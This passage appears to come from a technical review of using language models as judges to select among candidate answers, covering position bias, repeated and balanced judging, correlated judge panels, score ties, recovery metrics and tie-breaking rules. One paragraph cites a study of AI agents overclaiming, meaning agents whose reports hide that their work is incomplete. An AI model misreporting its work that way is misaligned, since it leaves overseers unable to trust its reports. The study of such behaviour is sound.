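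One successful system repeated its judge without shuffling. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver for a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. Three language models produce up to 29 candidates. GPT-5.2 then receives all of them in one prompt, along with their reasoning, and picks a first and second choice. The solver runs this judge three times, gives two points to each first choice and one to each second choice, and submits the two grids with the most points, because the benchmark allows two guesses. The system scored 72.9% on hidden puzzles, the highest verified score at the time.

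All three judge runs present the candidates in the same order. If GPT-5.2 tends to overlook candidates in the middle of a long list, for instance, it will tend to overlook the same ones in every run, and adding up the points won't correct this. Land names the fixed order as a limitation and suggests shuffling the candidates between runs, but did not test the effect.

On public puzzles, the solver got 128 of 167 test grids right. It failed on another 17 even though the pool contained a correct candidate, so shuffling or any other improvement in selection could have added at most 10 percentage points. It is not known whether candidate order contributed to these 17 failures. Land attributes several of them to ambiguous puzzles, where the examples fitted more than one rule and the judge chose the answer most candidates gave.

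### Repeating only when the verdicts conflict

Shuffling and voting on every pair takes many judge calls, and many pairs don't need it. *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeats only the doubtful comparisons. The judge compares each pair once in each order and stops if the same candidate wins both times. Otherwise it compares them again in both orders, and continues until one candidate has more votes in total or it has made 24 calls, 12 in each order.

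The method relies on a regularity that Vardasbi and colleagues found in three language models. They asked about each pair 12 times in each order. For all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one order. They suggest that a judge is consistent when its position bias and its preference on merit favor the same candidate, and that its verdicts may vary when the two conflict.

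This would explain how repetition can do better than a coin flip. Suppose a judge favours whichever candidate comes first but also rates A above B. It picks A every time A comes first, and occasionally when B does. Those occasional votes put A ahead, and the method can stop as soon as one appears because A is likely to stay ahead. If the judge always picks the first candidate, the votes stay level and the method ends in a tie after 24 calls.

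The tests covered 1,449 pairs of documents, where the judge had to choose the more relevant one, and 3,419 pairs of answers with a known preference. The method was as accurate as a majority vote over 24 calls while using 81% fewer calls on average, and it was more accurate than asking once in each order. A second version, which also asks the judge how confident it is and uses the answer to limit the number of repeats, used 87% fewer calls but was slightly less accurate.

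The number of calls saved depended on the judge. Two of the models needed between 3.1 and 3.6 calls per pair on average. The third needed 4.8 on the document pairs and 9.4 on the answer pairs. Each pair takes between 2 and 24 calls, so with an average of 9.4, up to a third of the answer pairs may have reached the limit. Vardasbi and colleagues do not name the models. They measure accuracy relative to the 24-call vote, so their results show how much of the benefit of repetition remains but not how often the final choice was right.

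Their data also show why a single correction for each judge may not work. On one set of answer pairs, the first model favoured the first answer in 30% of pairs and the last answer in 33%. These biases nearly cancel out, so a correction based on the average bias would change almost nothing, even though the order mattered in nearly two thirds of the pairs.

### How many calls does a stable verdict need?

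*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how quickly repeated verdicts settle on a majority. For each of 29 questions, two small OpenAI models compared the same pair of good answers 50 times, with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. The paper calls this the flip rate, but it isn't comparable with the flip rates from swap tests because it combines random variation with the effect of order.

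Consistency varied widely between questions. On 14 of them, only 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. Across all the questions, a single call matched the majority of the 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Three calls matched it about 90% of the time, and 11 calls were enough for 95%. The 15 less stable questions needed 15 calls to reach 90%. A selector that compares similar candidates from one model is likely to face many such unstable pairs.

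A verdict that matches the majority of 50 calls can still be wrong, because a judge may make the same mistake consistently. But there is some evidence that voting also improves accuracy. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did on average. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), repeated votes helped judges check whether AI agents had met a list of requirements, mainly by reducing random variation, but each additional vote helped less.

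Setting the temperature to zero is a cheaper way to reduce this variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it lowered the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But *Rating Roulette* found that turning off random sampling also made judges less accurate. A judge without random variation gives its most likely verdict every time, even when it is wrong.

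Some newer judges vary little when they repeat a judgment. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents eight times each, according to whether the agent admitted that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The judge may vary more when choosing between similar answers, which is a different task. But when a judge is this consistent, repeating the same prompt can do little to improve its accuracy.

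### Balancing longer lists

Two candidates can be listed in only two orders, but five can be listed in 120 and ten in more than 3.6 million. A common shortcut is to rotate the list instead of trying every order, so that each candidate appears in each position once. With three candidates, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB.

*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that rotation can leave some order effects untouched. The rotations ABC, BCA and CAB all give the same order when the candidates are placed in a circle, and a model may respond to this circular order. For instance, A may benefit from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. Two of these three conditions hold in every rotation, so averaging over rotations does not cancel the effect, and a test that uses only rotations can't detect it. Only one of the conditions holds in each of the reversed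 orders, CBA, BAC and ACB, so including them removes the effect.

For lists with an even number of items, a set of orders called a Williams square includes reversals without more calls than rotation. Yuan and Yuan compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions with six options, averaging the probabilities that a model gave each option across six orders. They checked how often the averaged answer changed when they started from a different initial order. It changed less often with Williams squares for all seven models, by 4.3 to 7.8 percentage points.

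Accuracy improved much less than consistency did. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share of changed answers fell from 14.2% with rotation to 9.7% with Williams squares, while accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.6%. Across all seven models, the average gain in accuracy was 0.69 points, which did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

Both methods did much better than a single order, which gave Qwen3.8-27B an accuracy of 64.0%. One likely reason is that probabilities contain more information than verdicts. If a judge gives A a 95% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other, its verdicts conflict, but the average of 70% favours A. These models were answering questions rather than judging written solutions, so a selector may not gain as much.

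Order can matter even when a judge sees only one candidate. The judge chooses a score from a rubric, which lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges tend to favour scores in certain positions on the list. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma 3 27B favoured the last. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

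Xu and colleagues then scored each text ten times with each of three methods: the usual order of scores every time, random orders, and a balanced set of five rotations and their reversals. They compared the average scores with human ratings for six judges on two datasets. Averages from balanced orders agreed with the human ratings detectably better than averages from the usual order in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. In the other four, balancing reduced the bias without clearly improving agreement. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

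Judging ten times in the usual order gave only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders, whereas three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%. But these judges ran at temperature zero, so ten calls with the same order gave nearly identical whole-number scores. Different orders gave different scores, which could average to a fraction. Some of the gain may therefore come from finer scores rather than from removing bias.

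In the study's best-of-N selection test, with four candidates per prompt, switching from the usual order to balanced orders changed the top candidate for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be due to broken ties rather than position bias, because whole-number scores often leave candidates tied and averaging can separate them. The study does not test whether the new top candidate was better.

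### Using several different judges

A panel of different models can outvote one judge's mistakes, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

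Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, then calculated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had only 2.18 effective votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, the number could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

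The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made little difference.

Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this. On items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the effective votes on the full set to 1.94.

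The result was similar when the same nine judges chose the better of two answers to 1,000 prompts. They had 1.99 effective votes, and the panel was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for its best member. All nine also leaned towards the answer shown first. If a panel like this sees each pair in only one order, its members' position biases add up instead of cancelling, so the order needs to vary between judges too.

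Comparing the panel with its best member sets a high standard, because finding the best judge requires labelled answers. On the sentence pairs, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was still 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

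## Why can a judge with good scores still fail to find the best candidate?

Scoring each candidate alone avoids order effects, but it can still lead to poor choices. Researchers often check this kind of judge by comparing its scores with trusted reference scores across many prompts. Landesberg found that a judge can do fairly well on this check and still be weak at selecting the best candidate. Its scores may mostly reflect which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. It may also give several candidates the same score, which leaves the choice to chance.

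### Differences between prompts and between candidates

Landesberg splits each score into two parts:

score = average score for the prompt + the candidate's deviation from that average.

All the candidates for a prompt share the same average score, so only their deviations from it determine which one scores highest. A correlation across all prompts and candidates mixes the averages with the deviations, as this invented example shows.

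| Prompt | Reference scores for A and B | Judge's scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 and 80 | 80 and 90 |
| Medium | 60 and 50 | 50 and 60 |
| Hard | 30 and 20 | 20 and 30 |

The judge gives the worse candidate the higher score every time. Its scores still correlate strongly with the reference scores (0.92), because both are much lower on the hard prompt than on the easy one. The within-prompt correlation, which uses only each score's deviation from its prompt's mean, is −1.

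Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four candidate answers to each. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The judge, which the paper names as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100 without explaining the score. The test used a stored reference score as a proxy for each answer's true quality.

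The overall correlation was 0.47, and Landesberg writes that teams often assume a judge is safe to use at that level. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27. The judge achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice, a measure called recovery. Its top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 25% for a random pick among four candidates with a single best one.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation came from agreement about which candidates were better within a prompt. The remaining 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had higher average scores.

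When quality and scores follow bell curves with the same spread and no candidates tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ. The top-scoring candidate is then, on average, as far above the mean in score as the best candidate is in quality. Only a fraction ρ of that lead in score carries over to quality, and the rest is noise, so the judge achieves a fraction ρ of the oracle's gain. A correlation of 0.27 would give a recovery of 27%. The actual recovery was 21.0%, and Landesberg attributes the difference to ties and other departures from these conditions.

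### Why so many candidates tie

The judge could have used 101 different scores but used only about 20. It gave the same score to both candidates in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16.1%. Its scores also understated differences in quality. For every 10 points that a candidate's reference score rose relative to the prompt's average, the judge's score rose by only 1.8 points on average. A judge that scores in steps of about five will often give two candidates the same score when the difference is that small.

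Ties do the most harm when they are for the highest score. Landesberg reports that at least two candidates shared the highest score for 99% of prompts. If the system picks among these candidates at random, it can find a single best candidate at most half the time.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found that other judges also use few of the scores available to them. Three judges scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 different scores, and between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five.

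Counting distinct scores overstates how finely a judge distinguishes answers, because the judge may use some scores only once or twice. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate how many equally common scores would produce the same variety. For example, if two random answers have a 10% chance of getting the same score, the scale counts as having ten levels. By this measure and a related one, the scale from 0 to 100 had the equivalent of 7 to 12 levels, only two to three times as many as a scale from 1 to 5.

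For each of three formats, the table shows how often the top score was tied and how often the selected answer was one that GPT-4 had rated highest. A random choice would be one of GPT-4's top-rated answers 36% of the time. The ranges cover the three judges.

| Format | Prompts with a tied top score | Selections that matched GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
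| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The scoring format explained 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge explained less than 1%. This is partly because a judge that can only accept or reject must give two randomly chosen answers the same verdict at least half the time.

Some judges also give most candidates scores near one end of the scale, and when that end is the top, the best candidates are hard to tell apart. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tests judges on research-level mathematics, two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions scores near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the range.

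Common measures of agreement can hide these ties. When Landesberg's judge gave two candidates different scores, it agreed with the reference about which was better 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers the figure to 55.2%, not far above chance.

Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, can also be high when a judge fails to single out the best candidate. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the correct order of three candidates is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Tau-b is about 0.82 out of 1, but a selector that breaks the tie at random would pick A only half the time. For two of the three judges in their study, the accept-or-reject format had the highest tau-b even though it produced the most ties.

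It is less clear how much coarse scores reduce recovery. In a simulation by Landesberg, a judge recovered 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 score levels, 51.1% with ten and 40.8% with five. If a scale from 0 to 100 is equivalent to 7 to 12 levels in practice, the loss would be closer to that for ten levels than for 20.

Landesberg also rounded the judge's real scores to 20 levels, found that recovery didn't change, and takes this as evidence that coarse scores are not the whole problem. But the judge was already using only about 20 different scores, so the rounding could remove little detail.

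### Does comparing candidates directly help?

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one when comparing them directly. To test this, Landesberg compared two sets of judgments on 7,000 pairs. One set used the separate scores from 0 to 100, and for the other, GPT-5 received both answers together and chose A, B or a tie.

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
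| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

When the answers were scored separately, 3,662 pairs tied even though the reference favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. These two figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Across the whole test, the accuracy of direct comparison rose from 66.3% when the answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

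The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates per prompt. The same model either scored each candidate separately, which took four calls, or compared all six pairs. Landesberg also calculated the result of using only four of the six comparisons.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
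| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full set of comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. However, the test was small, and both judges did worse with six comparisons than with only four of those six. More information would normally help, so chance may have affected these results considerably.

A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts suggested the opposite. Combining the available comparisons gave a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But each prompt had, on average, fewer than two of the six possible comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

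Gondara and colleagues also found less benefit from comparisons than the test on 7,000 pairs would suggest. For all three judges, a tournament among the candidates matched GPT-4's top choice less often than scoring them from 0 to 100 did. The tournament showed each pair in only one order, and the first candidate in the list always appeared first in the prompt. One judge chose the first candidate in 67.5% of four-candidate lists, so position bias explains at least part of the poor result.

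### Whose scores count as correct?

Landesberg takes the reference scores from an earlier project, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), and acknowledges that they are only proxies for true quality. The prompts come from a website that collects human votes, but the scores are GPT-5's ratings from 0 to 100. Recovery in the main test therefore measures how well the selector finds answers that GPT-5 rates highly, and people might have preferred different ones.

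The judge in the earlier project was GPT-4.1-nano, a model about 16 times cheaper to run. The later paper names GPT-5 as the judge, the same version that produced the reference scores. If that is right, GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.47 with its own earlier ratings of the same answers.

Another possibility is that GPT-4.1-nano produced the scores in the main test. In a separate test against ratings by GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, close to the main test's 0.47 and 0.27, although its recovery was only 2%. GPT-5 did far better in the test with 40 prompts, where its separate scores recovered 79.8%. The later paper also gives the judge's temperature as zero, which Landesberg and Narayan say was not available for GPT-5 when they ran their experiments.

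These clues do not settle the question, but they make 21.0% an unreliable estimate of GPT-5's ability. If the separate scores on the 7,000 pairs came from GPT-4.1-nano and the direct comparisons from GPT-5, some of the gain would be due to the stronger model. This could explain why comparisons did not help in the four-candidate test, where one model did both the scoring and the comparing.

The difference between judging prompts and judging candidates does not depend on which model gave the scores, and it also appears when labels are objective. Landesberg tested 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 candidates labelled correct or incorrect. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller than in the chat data. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, so a judge could gain less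 from recognizing easy problems.

### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg also had five judges score the same four candidates for 500 of the chat prompts. The agreement column covers only pairs in which the judge gave the two candidates different scores.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Ties | Agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
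| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation for every judge, but GPT-5.2 still recovered more than two thirds of the possible gain. As an OpenAI model, it may favor some of the same answers as GPT-5, which would help it if GPT-5 also produced the reference scores for this test.

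When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave two candidates different scores, they agreed with the reference about equally often. But GPT-5.2 gave tied scores to far fewer pairs, probably separating some of the closer ones that Claude Sonnet 4 left tied, and its recovery was 22 points higher.

Recovery was within about six points of the within-prompt correlation for all five judges, much as the idealized formula predicts. The match was less close on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, where a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 came with a recovery of 86.7%. Landesberg suggests that selecting from four candidates becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4, but this threshold comes from the chat data and may not apply elsewhere.

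### Easy pairs and samples from one model

The choice of candidates can make the same judge look much better or worse. Each prompt in the main test had a fifth answer, which a model had deliberately made unhelpful. Adding it to the pool raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge got credit for avoiding this obviously bad answer, which it ranked correctly against the others 98.2% of the time, but it was no better at choosing among the original four.

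A judge's score on a test set with many bad answers can therefore be a misleading guide to how well it will perform when all the candidates are plausible. Recovery has the same problem, because a judge can also raise its recovery by avoiding the bad answers.

In best-of-N selection, the candidates are usually samples from one model. Landesberg tested this case on only 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main test, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, 69.4% of pairs tied, and recovery was 2.2%.

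Top-1 accuracy was 27.4%. With so few prompts, random selection could easily have scored the same, or several points higher or lower. The result suggests that a judge with a high correlation can still be very weak at selecting among samples from one model, but it isn't enough to establish how weak selection usually is. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 43.6% in the test of five judges and 26.2% in the test with 100 prompts, so its performance depends heavily on the prompts, candidates and reference scores.

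### Why better calibration does not help

Calibration can improve a judge's scores by learning from labelled examples how to convert them to the reference scale. If the scores are all 20 points too high, for instance, calibration can correct this. But the usual method never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't make the judge prefer a better candidate. Across the five judges, it raised the overall correlation by an average of 23%, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

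Landesberg then added answer length to the calibration, which separated candidates with equal scores. Recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but agreement with the reference on pairs with different scores fell by 3.7 points. The paper concludes that length broke the ties without reflecting quality.

Another possible explanation is that breaking ties changes which pairs count towards agreement. Suppose a judge scores the two answers differently in 40 of 100 pairs and is right on 30 of them, or 75%. If a system settles the other 60 at random, it gets 30 of those right on average, for a total of 60. Now suppose it settles them by length instead and gets 33 right. The total rises to 63, but all 100 pairs now count towards agreement, which falls from 75% to 63%.

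Length could therefore be a weak but useful guide even though agreement fell. The calibration could also have reversed the order of some candidates that had not tied, so the averages alone don't show how well length broke ties.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

Much of the information that would separate tied candidates may already exist inside the judge. A system usually takes the score that the judge rates as most likely and discards the rest, but it can also average all the possible scores, weighting each score s by its probability p(s):

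average score = Σ s × p(s).

Suppose a judge using a scale from 1 to 5 gives candidate A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. It gives candidate B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, so they tie, even though the average is 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B.

*TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general argument that taking a judge's most likely score discards differences between score distributions that the probability-weighted average can preserve. Two different distributions can have the same average, as when one puts all its probability on 3 and the other splits it evenly between 2 and 4, but exact ties become rare when the probabilities can take almost any value. Gondara and colleagues note that their results on ties apply only to judges that report their most likely score, and that averaging would make even an accept-or-reject scale nearly continuous.

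*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which AI agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash read two attempts at a task and scored each. With ordinary scores, 26.7% of pairs tied. Averaging over the probabilities removed all the ties and gave the successful attempt the higher score 74.7% of the time. This was about as accurate as averaging 16 ordinary scores per attempt, which still left 5.5% of pairs tied.

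Two attempts to speed up a database query looked similar, but only one agent had properly checked that the faster query returned the same results. Kwok and colleagues compared the two attempts 100 times.

| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

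With ordinary scores and random tie-breaking, a system would choose correctly in about 56 of the 100 runs. Averaging raises this to 69, or to 77 with a finer scale. But the averages put the wrong attempt ahead in 23 to 31 runs, which the ordinary scores never did. Averaging also removes the ties that would warn a system that the judge is unsure, although a very small gap between the averages could serve the same purpose.

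As part of a larger system, the method improved the final choice but remained well short of the oracle. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. The success rate was 83.1% for a single attempt, 86.5% for the system's choice and 92.1% for the oracle, so the system recovered about 38% of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it recovered about 25% when choosing among three attempts by different models. The system also scored each pair eight times and used three separate criteria, so averaging over probabilities accounts for only part of the gain.

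Token probabilities are not always a good guide to how sure a judge should be. Landesberg compared them with reference preferences on 490 pairs, where the judge answered only "A" or "B". When the judge gave A a probability above 80%, that probability averaged 98%, but A was better in only 61% of cases. Asking the judge to state the probability that A was better reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12. This test used direct comparisons, so it doesn't show that averaging over a range of scores fails, but it suggests that method should be checked for each judge and prompt.

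Some leading models don't provide their token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround. Another option is to have the judge score each candidate several times, with random sampling turned on, and average the results. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* did this with 64 calls per candidate for its GPT-OSS judges. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tied top score from 99% to 29%.

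Accuracy rose much less, from 48.4% to 51.4%. The paper does not explain why this starting point is so much higher than the 31.6% in the main test, but the small gain suggests that many of the separated ties went to the wrong candidate. Most of the gain was possible with fewer calls. The system stopped if one candidate led by at least 10 points after the first round of scoring, and otherwise rescored only the top two, up to three scores each. This gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt, compared with 20 for scoring all four candidates five times.

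## What should happen when the judge cannot separate the candidates?

Finer scores and repeated scoring break some ties, but a selector still needs a rule for candidates that are still tied. A tie does no harm when the tied candidates all give the same final answer or are all wrong. It matters when only some are right, and the best rule then depends on how the tie came about.

### Five kinds of tie

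**Equal scores** come from judging candidates one at a time, and often reflect a coarse scale rather than equal quality.

**An explicit tie verdict** means that the judge saw both candidates and declined to choose. People do this most often when the choice is hard. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that the median tie rate across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena votes was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. In Landesberg's test of direct comparison, which used prompts from the same website, the judge called only 3.9% of pairs a tie. The answers came from different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that model judges may use this verdict less than people do.

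A judge's verdicts are contradictory when swapping the order of the candidates changes its choice. Many systems count these verdicts as ties, although the judge never rated the candidates as equal.

Tied votes can reflect the judge's position bias more than the candidates' quality. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), judges compared each pair using two prompts and both orders, which gave four votes. With the temperature at zero, one Qwen judge produced 929 two-to-two ties, and in 905 of them it had picked the first position all four times. Identical calls disagreed on at most 0.6% of pairs, so randomness can't explain this pattern. A prompt that nudged the judge towards the second position reduced first-position ties by 5.9 percentage points and increased second-position ties by 2.9.

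An odd number of voters prevents a tied vote only if there are two possible verdicts. Kohli's nine judges could not tie when choosing between two answers, but with three labels they split 3–3–3 or 4–4–1 on 1.1% of items in one dataset and 0.4% in another. Adding an "equal" option to a pairwise comparison makes the same splits possible.

**Cycles** occur when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles among three models' answers to the same instruction, averaging the judge's preferences over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles in 4% to 8% of cases, with the highest rate when all three models were similar in ability. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. Deciding each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent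 than chance. Both judges are now old, and the candidates came from different models.

A cycle can affect the result without anyone noticing. *Joint Consistency* gives an example from a 2025 mathematics competition, with six candidates and a correct answer of 254. The judge gave 254 a 99% chance of being better than 2, and 2 a 90% chance of being better than 128, but gave 254 only a 40% chance of being better than 128. In the knockout, 128 eliminated 254 and then lost to 2, so the system returned 2 without ever pairing it with 254. The paper's proposed method also uses the strength of each preference, so a narrow loss counts for less than a heavy one. Combining this with the judge's separate scores put 254 first.

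### Comparing the rules on one tie

In the earlier example, candidates A to E answered 56, 8, 8, 56 and 8, and the correct answer is 56. If a pointwise judge gives A, B and C a score of 90 and D and E a score of 70, the selector must choose among A, B and C, of which only A is correct.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Correct 1 time in 3 |
| First in the list | Returns A, which is correct, but C, which is wrong, if the list is reversed |
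| Most common answer among the tied | Returns 8, which is wrong |
| Knockout among A, B and C | Correct 69% of the time |
| Group identical answers, then compare A with B | Correct 80% of the time |
| Abstain | Returns nothing |

The two rows with comparisons assume that the judge picks the correct candidate in 80% of pairs where one is right and the other wrong.

The average success rate of random choice equals the share of tied candidates that are correct. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) uses this average as the baseline for judging other tie-breaking rules. A fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, will usually score above or below this average because of which candidates it happens to favour, so beating the average on one set of problems is weak evidence that a rule is good. In this example, choosing at random among the tied candidates is worse than ignoring the judge and choosing at random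 from all five original candidates, two of which were correct.

**Taking the first candidate** is a common way to break ties because it is simple and repeatable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for instance, has judges score each response from 0 to 100 and gives ties to the response generated first. If all candidates are independent samples from one model, their order contains no information, so this rule does as well as random choice on average. When candidates tie, the choice still depends on their order, even if the judge scored each one separately. This favors earlier candidates systematically if the list has a meaningful order, such as one model's answers before another's. That bias may help, for example if the list starts with the greedy answer and that answer is usually better than the samples.

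**Voting among the tied candidates** fails here because two of the three made the same mistake. If the judge had tied A, B and D instead, voting would have returned 56. Voting adds little when the majority is wrong, which is when a judge is most needed.

A secondary feature such as length helps only if it is related to quality among the tied candidates. Landesberg found only a small gain from adding length, which suggests that this relationship may be weak.

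**A further comparison** uses new information from the judge, but its value depends on which candidates are compared. B and C give the same answer, so comparing them wastes a call. Comparing A with both of them also gives the judge two chances to reject the only correct candidate. If A sits out the opening match of a three-way knockout, it needs one win and has an 80% chance of being chosen. Otherwise it needs two wins, and its chance is 64% if the judge's errors are independent. The average over random draws is 69%. A round-robin that settles cycles at random gives the same figure.

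Grouping identical answers first leaves one comparison, between 56 and 8. *Joint Consistency* similarly saves calls on large pools by comparing a few samples from each group of answers instead of every pair of candidates. Like voting, grouping only works for answers that a program can match. It also matters which candidate represents each group, because a correct answer may come with a poor explanation that makes the judge less likely to choose it.

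**Abstaining** makes sense when a wrong answer carries a large penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer scores zero. A guess that is right with probability p is worthwhile if p is greater than (1 − p)c. A random choice among A, B and C is therefore worthwhile only if c is below 0.5, while a choice based on the 80% comparison is worthwhile if c is below 4.

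**Sampling more** can mean asking the judge again or generating more candidates. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) discusses breaking ties between answers with extra votes, but notes that there is no fixed limit on how many may be needed. It describes choosing at random as only slightly worse. Extra votes also favour the answer the model gives most often, so if the model in the example really does answer 8 more often than 56, generating more candidates and voting will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

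### How much depends on the rule?

In JETTS, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built to test judges as selectors, judges rated ten candidates per problem on a scale of 1 to 5. When candidates tied for the top score, the researchers kept them all and reported the minimum, average and maximum result, which shows how much a tie can leave undecided. For example, if three candidates share the top score and two of them are correct, the minimum is 0, the average is 2/3 and the maximum is 1.

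The ranges were wide because judges were lenient and often gave several candidates a 4 or 5. The most lenient judges consistently gave all ten candidates the same high score. Zhou and colleagues write that with random tie-breaking, performance could swing "from extremely poor to near oracle".

For Llama 3.1 8B on hard problems from the MATH dataset, for example, a random candidate was correct 22.0% of the time, and oracle selection would have been correct 53.5% of the time. A judge that tied all ten candidates on every problem would therefore have an average accuracy of 22.0% and a maximum of 53.5%. Its minimum would be the share of problems on which all ten candidates were correct.

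However, random tie-breaking would almost never reach either extreme, because it would need good or bad luck on nearly all of the test's 1,324 problems. If each choice were random and independent, overall accuracy would usually fall within three percentage points of the average. The maximum is the most that any tie-breaking rule could achieve, and the minimum is what a rule would score if it always chose a wrong candidate when one was available. For a user with a single problem, though, the choice can still decide whether the answer is right.

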